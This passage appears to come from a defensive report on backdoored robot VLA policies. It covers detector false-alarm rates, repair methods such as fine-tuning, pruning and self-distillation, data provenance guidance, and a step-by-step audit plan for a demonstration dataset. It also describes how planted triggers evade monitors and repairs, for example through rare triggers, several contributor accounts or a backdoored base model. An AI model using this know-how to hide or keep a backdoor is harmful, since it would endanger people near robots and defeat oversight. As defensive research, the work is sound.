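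### How many alarms are real?

Podolinsky and colleagues give the formula for the probability that an alarm is real. If a share π of rollouts contains the trigger, *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, it is

π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contains the trigger. Of 100,000 rollouts, 100 would be triggered, and TMT would catch 83 of them at the detection rate measured for GoBA on new tasks. It would also flag 8.6% of the 99,900 clean rollouts, or about 8,600, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

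The same detector would be quite useful for ordinary failures because they are much more common than activated backdoors. If 30% of rollouts failed, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 81% of its alarms would be real. But if 99 of 100 alarms are false, as with backdoors, an operator will soon stop checking them.

TMT does much better when all the tasks are known. Its detection rate is then 95.4% and its false-alarm rate 0.6%, so about one alarm in seven would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 83.4%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%, or one in 1,200 clean rollouts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,600 clean rollouts with no alarms, roughly ten times as many as the GoBA test on new tasks appears to have used.

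The rate of one in 1,000 is only an assumption, and an attacker who leaves the object on the workbench can make the trigger much more common. Suppose a robot does 200 rollouts a day. At TMT's rates for new tasks, the monitor would normally raise about 17 alarms a day, but about 167 on a day when the trigger was always in view. The operator would easily notice the increase and could remove objects one at a time to see when the alarms fall, although a sudden rise could also mean that the robot has started an unfamiliar job. If the trigger appears in only one rollout, its alarm would be one of about 18 that day, so the operator would see no such rise.

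## What can be done with a dataset or policy that remains suspect?

An owner who distrusts a policy can discard it or try to repair it. Most repairs that researchers have tried on robot policies either leave the backdoor working or ruin the policy. An owner may still want to try repair if training took weeks, or if they have the weights but no data to retrain on.

### Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations

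The usual repair is to train the policy further on demonstrations the owner trusts. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their screw-sorting robot at three levels, labeled 2%, 4% and 8%. With the trigger in view, the attack still worked in 4, 4 and 3 of 5 rollouts respectively, and the robot completed its task in none of them. They don't explain what the percentages measure. If these are shares of the 50 or so original demonstrations, they correspond to one, two and four clean recordings, which would be a weak test.

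Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored policy on clean data for longer. In simulation, the policy completed the attacker's task in 86% of triggered rollouts before fine-tuning, 77% after 1,000 steps and 73% after 5,000. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95% to 90%, so part of the drop in the attack's success probably came from the robot getting worse at handling objects in general.

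Clean demonstrations don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the policy to respond to it differently. The backdoor fades only if the new training happens to overwrite the weights it depends on. This seems to have happened to BadVLA in tests by Zhou and colleagues, but not to their own INFUSE backdoor. In SimplerEnv, another simulator, attack success rates after clean fine-tuning were 39% for BadVLA and 92% for INFUSE. An owner can't tell in advance whether a policy's backdoor is the kind that fades.

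The attacker controlled training in both INFUSE and Huang and colleagues' study, so these results are weaker evidence about backdoors planted through demonstrations alone. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who contributed data, but ran only five rollouts per level.

### Cutting out part of the network

Pruning removes units that look suspicious, typically those that stay inactive on clean inputs. Fu and colleagues applied fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, to policies with the INFUSE backdoor. In one LIBERO suite, the pruned policy completed 0 of 500 ordinary tasks. In incomplete runs on the other three suites, the pruned policies completed 43%, 1% and 0% of ordinary tasks. The policy that completed 43% completed none of 149 tasks with the trigger present, so the backdoor apparently remained even though pruning had removed much of the policy's ability to do ordinary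 tasks.

Weight auditing, a gentler method, compares the policy with a clean version of its base model, ranks the parts of the network by how much their weights have changed, and resets those that changed most. When Fu and colleagues reset a fifth of the parts, the policies still completed 89% to nearly 100% of ordinary tasks. With the trigger present, the BadVLA policies completed almost no tasks, while the INFUSE policies completed 77% and 61% in two suites but only 15% and 1% in the other two. The method also needs a clean base model, which a customer may not have if the publisher planted the backdoor.

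Li and colleagues' tests of Bera on real robots included a method that reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the policy to neutralise it. With their checkerboard trigger in view, hazardous movements fell from 93% of trials to 62% on OpenVLA and 53% on DexGraspVLA, still far too many for a robot working near people.

Results are more encouraging for models that only describe images or answer questions about them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which briefly fine-tunes the suspect model on 64 clean samples to get a reference model, then removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor has taken over. This cut the attack success rate to 0% for six attacks on two models and two tasks. In one of these settings, ordinary fine-tuning left five of the six attacks with success rates above 83%. In another,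 fine-tuning removed a backdoor but reduced the model's score on ordinary questions from 84 to 9.

OrthoPurify changes only the adapter, a small part of such a model, which may not be enough for a robot. *VLA-Forget* (2026), a study of removing unwanted behaviour from VLA models, points out that the behaviour can be spread across visual features, the links between images and words, and learned patterns of action. Editing only the vision part may leave those patterns in place.

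### Retraining with the trigger in view

Repair worked much better when the training scenes contained the trigger. *TMT* describes a method called self-distillation, in which the backdoored policy is its own teacher. The software sets up two copies of a scene, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the policy, the teacher *T*, chooses actions from the clean image *o*, and the software carries them out in both scenes. A second copy, the student *S*, learns to choose the same actions from either image. If *õ* is the image with the trigger, training minimises

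‖*S*(*o*) − *T*(*o*)‖² + ‖*S*(*õ*) − *T*(*o*)‖²

The first term preserves the robot's ordinary skills, and the second overwrites its response to the trigger. On LIBERO's long tasks, the success rate with the trigger present rose from 0% to 92% for BadVLA, 0.4% to 95% for GoBA, and 0% to 96% for DropVLA. The success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The owner has to know the trigger to build these scenes, so self-distillation is a way to repair a policy after an incident, once an operator has worked out that the box caused it. It gives no assurance about a second trigger that nobody has found. Pairing scenes is also harder outside a simulator, because the same commands won't move a real arm and real objects exactly the same way twice. As with painting over the trigger, the arm may also hit an object that the policy has learned to ignore.

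### Signatures and official guidance

An owner who still has the demonstrations can remove the poisoned ones and retrain the policy, which is safer than repairing its weights. Good records make the poisoned demonstrations easier to trace. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a signed, append-only log of where data came from and how they changed. It also recommends cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters a file) and a signature from whoever revises the data. For robot data, the log could name the operator, arm and cameras for every episode.

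Signatures reveal when someone has swapped a file after its release, but they don't catch a contributor who signs a poisoned recording, because they show only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Once a reviewer has found one bad episode, a log of who contributed each episode shows which others came from the same person. The log takes little effort to keep from the start but may be impossible to reconstruct for an old dataset pooled from community contributions.

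A log can also make forgery harder. Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned episodes from existing frames, without recording anything new. A laboratory could make this more difficult by asking for the raw camera files and motor readings, but that wouldn't stop someone who steers the arm to the wrong object while recording.

Signatures have to cover the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and metadata that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the complete bundle prevents it. In a robot dataset, that means signing the instructions and action tables as well as the videos.

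The NSA guidance also advises customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of *known* compromised data, but a supplier who has never looked for a backdoor could honestly sign one.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes a section on backdoor poisoning in its classification of attacks on machine learning and cites Wenger and colleagues' experiment with physical triggers. It recommends data filtering, trigger reconstruction and model inspection, but warns that most of these defences were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. It also notes that filters work less well when the attacker controls only a small share of the data, as in most of the robot attacks.

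### Leaving out one contributor

Once the laboratory knows who made each episode, it can look for poisoned episodes without a list of candidate triggers, because the trigger is already in the recorded images. Suppose five people each contributed 100 demonstrations. The laboratory trains a policy without the first person's data, runs it on the images from that person's recordings, and compares its predicted actions with the recorded ones. It then does the same for the other four. A policy trained without the poisoned episodes should keep the gripper closed while lifting a screw, so a recording in which the gripper drops the screw would stand out.

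This check works only if the contributors' tasks and camera positions overlap. Otherwise the policy's actions will differ from everything the excluded contributor recorded, and the laboratory can only look for episodes where the difference is unusually large. The starting weights must also come from a model that never trained on the excluded data. One attacker with several accounts could defeat the check, because some of the poisoned episodes would remain in every training set.

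The check requires five extra training runs. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned each version of SmolVLA for 40,000 steps on a workstation with a consumer graphics card, so a small laboratory could do the extra runs. The argument for the check is based on how policies learn backdoors rather than on a measured detection rate for object triggers.

A related defence in NIST's list, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the data into separate parts and trains a model on each. If each of five contributors supplies one part and the models vote, four clean policies would outvote a poisoned one that outputs a command to open the gripper. Voting on arm movements is harder. If two policies steer left around an obstacle and two steer right, averaging their outputs would send the arm straight into it. Each policy would also have only a fifth of the data to train on.

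### Changing the objects in the images

A laboratory can also try to break the link between the trigger and the planted action by masking everything except the task objects, both in training and when the robot is running. This would hide a trigger at the edge of a workbench, but the dropped screws would still be in the data. If 10% of the demonstrations end in a drop and the trigger is hidden, the policy may learn to drop screws at random. Masking therefore can't replace removing the bad episodes.

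The alternative is to add objects to clean episodes. Suppose a mug appears in five poisoned episodes and nowhere else. If the laboratory pastes it into 45 clean episodes, only 10% of the episodes with the mug will include a drop, instead of all of them. Doing this for 40 objects found in the recordings would add about four objects to each clean episode. Wenger and colleagues found that pasted sunglasses could stand in for real ones when planting a backdoor, so pasted mugs might help prevent one. But a policy might learn to tell a pasted mug from a real one and keep the backdoor for the real one.

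### Recording the demonstrations again

Replacing a random sample of the demonstrations does little good. If five of 500 are poisoned, re-recording 50 has a 41% chance of replacing at least one poisoned demonstration, and those that remain may be enough for a backdoor. The new recordings are more useful as a trusted reference for checking the rest.

Re-recording everything may take less time than expected. Bühler and Schutera's episodes last 15 seconds. At two minutes each, including the time to reset the scene, 500 such demonstrations would take about 17 hours. If a laboratory has the right robot and objects, re-recording is probably its best option because it removes the outside contributors.

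### A plan for 500 demonstrations

Suppose the laboratory can't record the demonstrations again. It has 500 episodes of 15 seconds from five contributors, with 40 different objects in view, and wants to use them to fine-tune a downloaded VLA model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Check the signatures on the dataset and the model, and set aside episodes of unknown origin.
2. Have two people watch every episode separately, which takes each of them about two hours. They compare the robot's actions with the original instruction and note every mistake and every object in view. Then look for objects that keep appearing with the same mistake.
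3. Train five policies, each without one contributor's data, and review the episodes where the predictions and recordings differ most. The dataset filters described earlier can suggest more episodes to review.
4. Delete the bad episodes, set aside everything else from the same contributor, and train the final policy from the original base weights.
5. Put the 40 objects in front of the robot, four at a time, in 100 random arrangements, so that each object appears ten times. At 90 seconds per rollout, this takes two and a half hours.
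6. Train a small policy from scratch on the same demonstrations and repeat the tests. If only the VLA model misbehaves around an object, suspect its base model.
7. Clear the workspace of everything the tasks don't need, and use a runtime monitor that stops the arm.

If a trigger works in half of the arrangements, the chance that all ten tests in step 5 miss it is about 0.1%. If it works in only a fifth of them, as the blue cube did on a real arm, the chance is 11%.

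| Check | Attacker | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Someone who alters files after release | Poison already present at signing |
| Watching every episode | Data contributor | Planted behaviour that looks correct |
| Leaving out contributors | Data contributor | Several accounts working together |
| Testing recorded objects | Mainly a data contributor | Object states, starting poses and unusual combinations |
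| Small policy from scratch | Publisher of the base model | Triggers that nobody tests |
| Clear workspace and monitor | Any of them | An object that someone brings in and the monitor misses |

The base model is the weakest point. Its publisher could have chosen a trigger that appears in none of the 500 demonstrations, and the laboratory's fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Using the small policy instead of the VLA model would avoid this risk, unless the small policy contains a pretrained vision network, which could also have a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' robots learned to sort screws from only about 50 demonstrations, so the laboratory may not need the downloaded model for a few fixed tasks.
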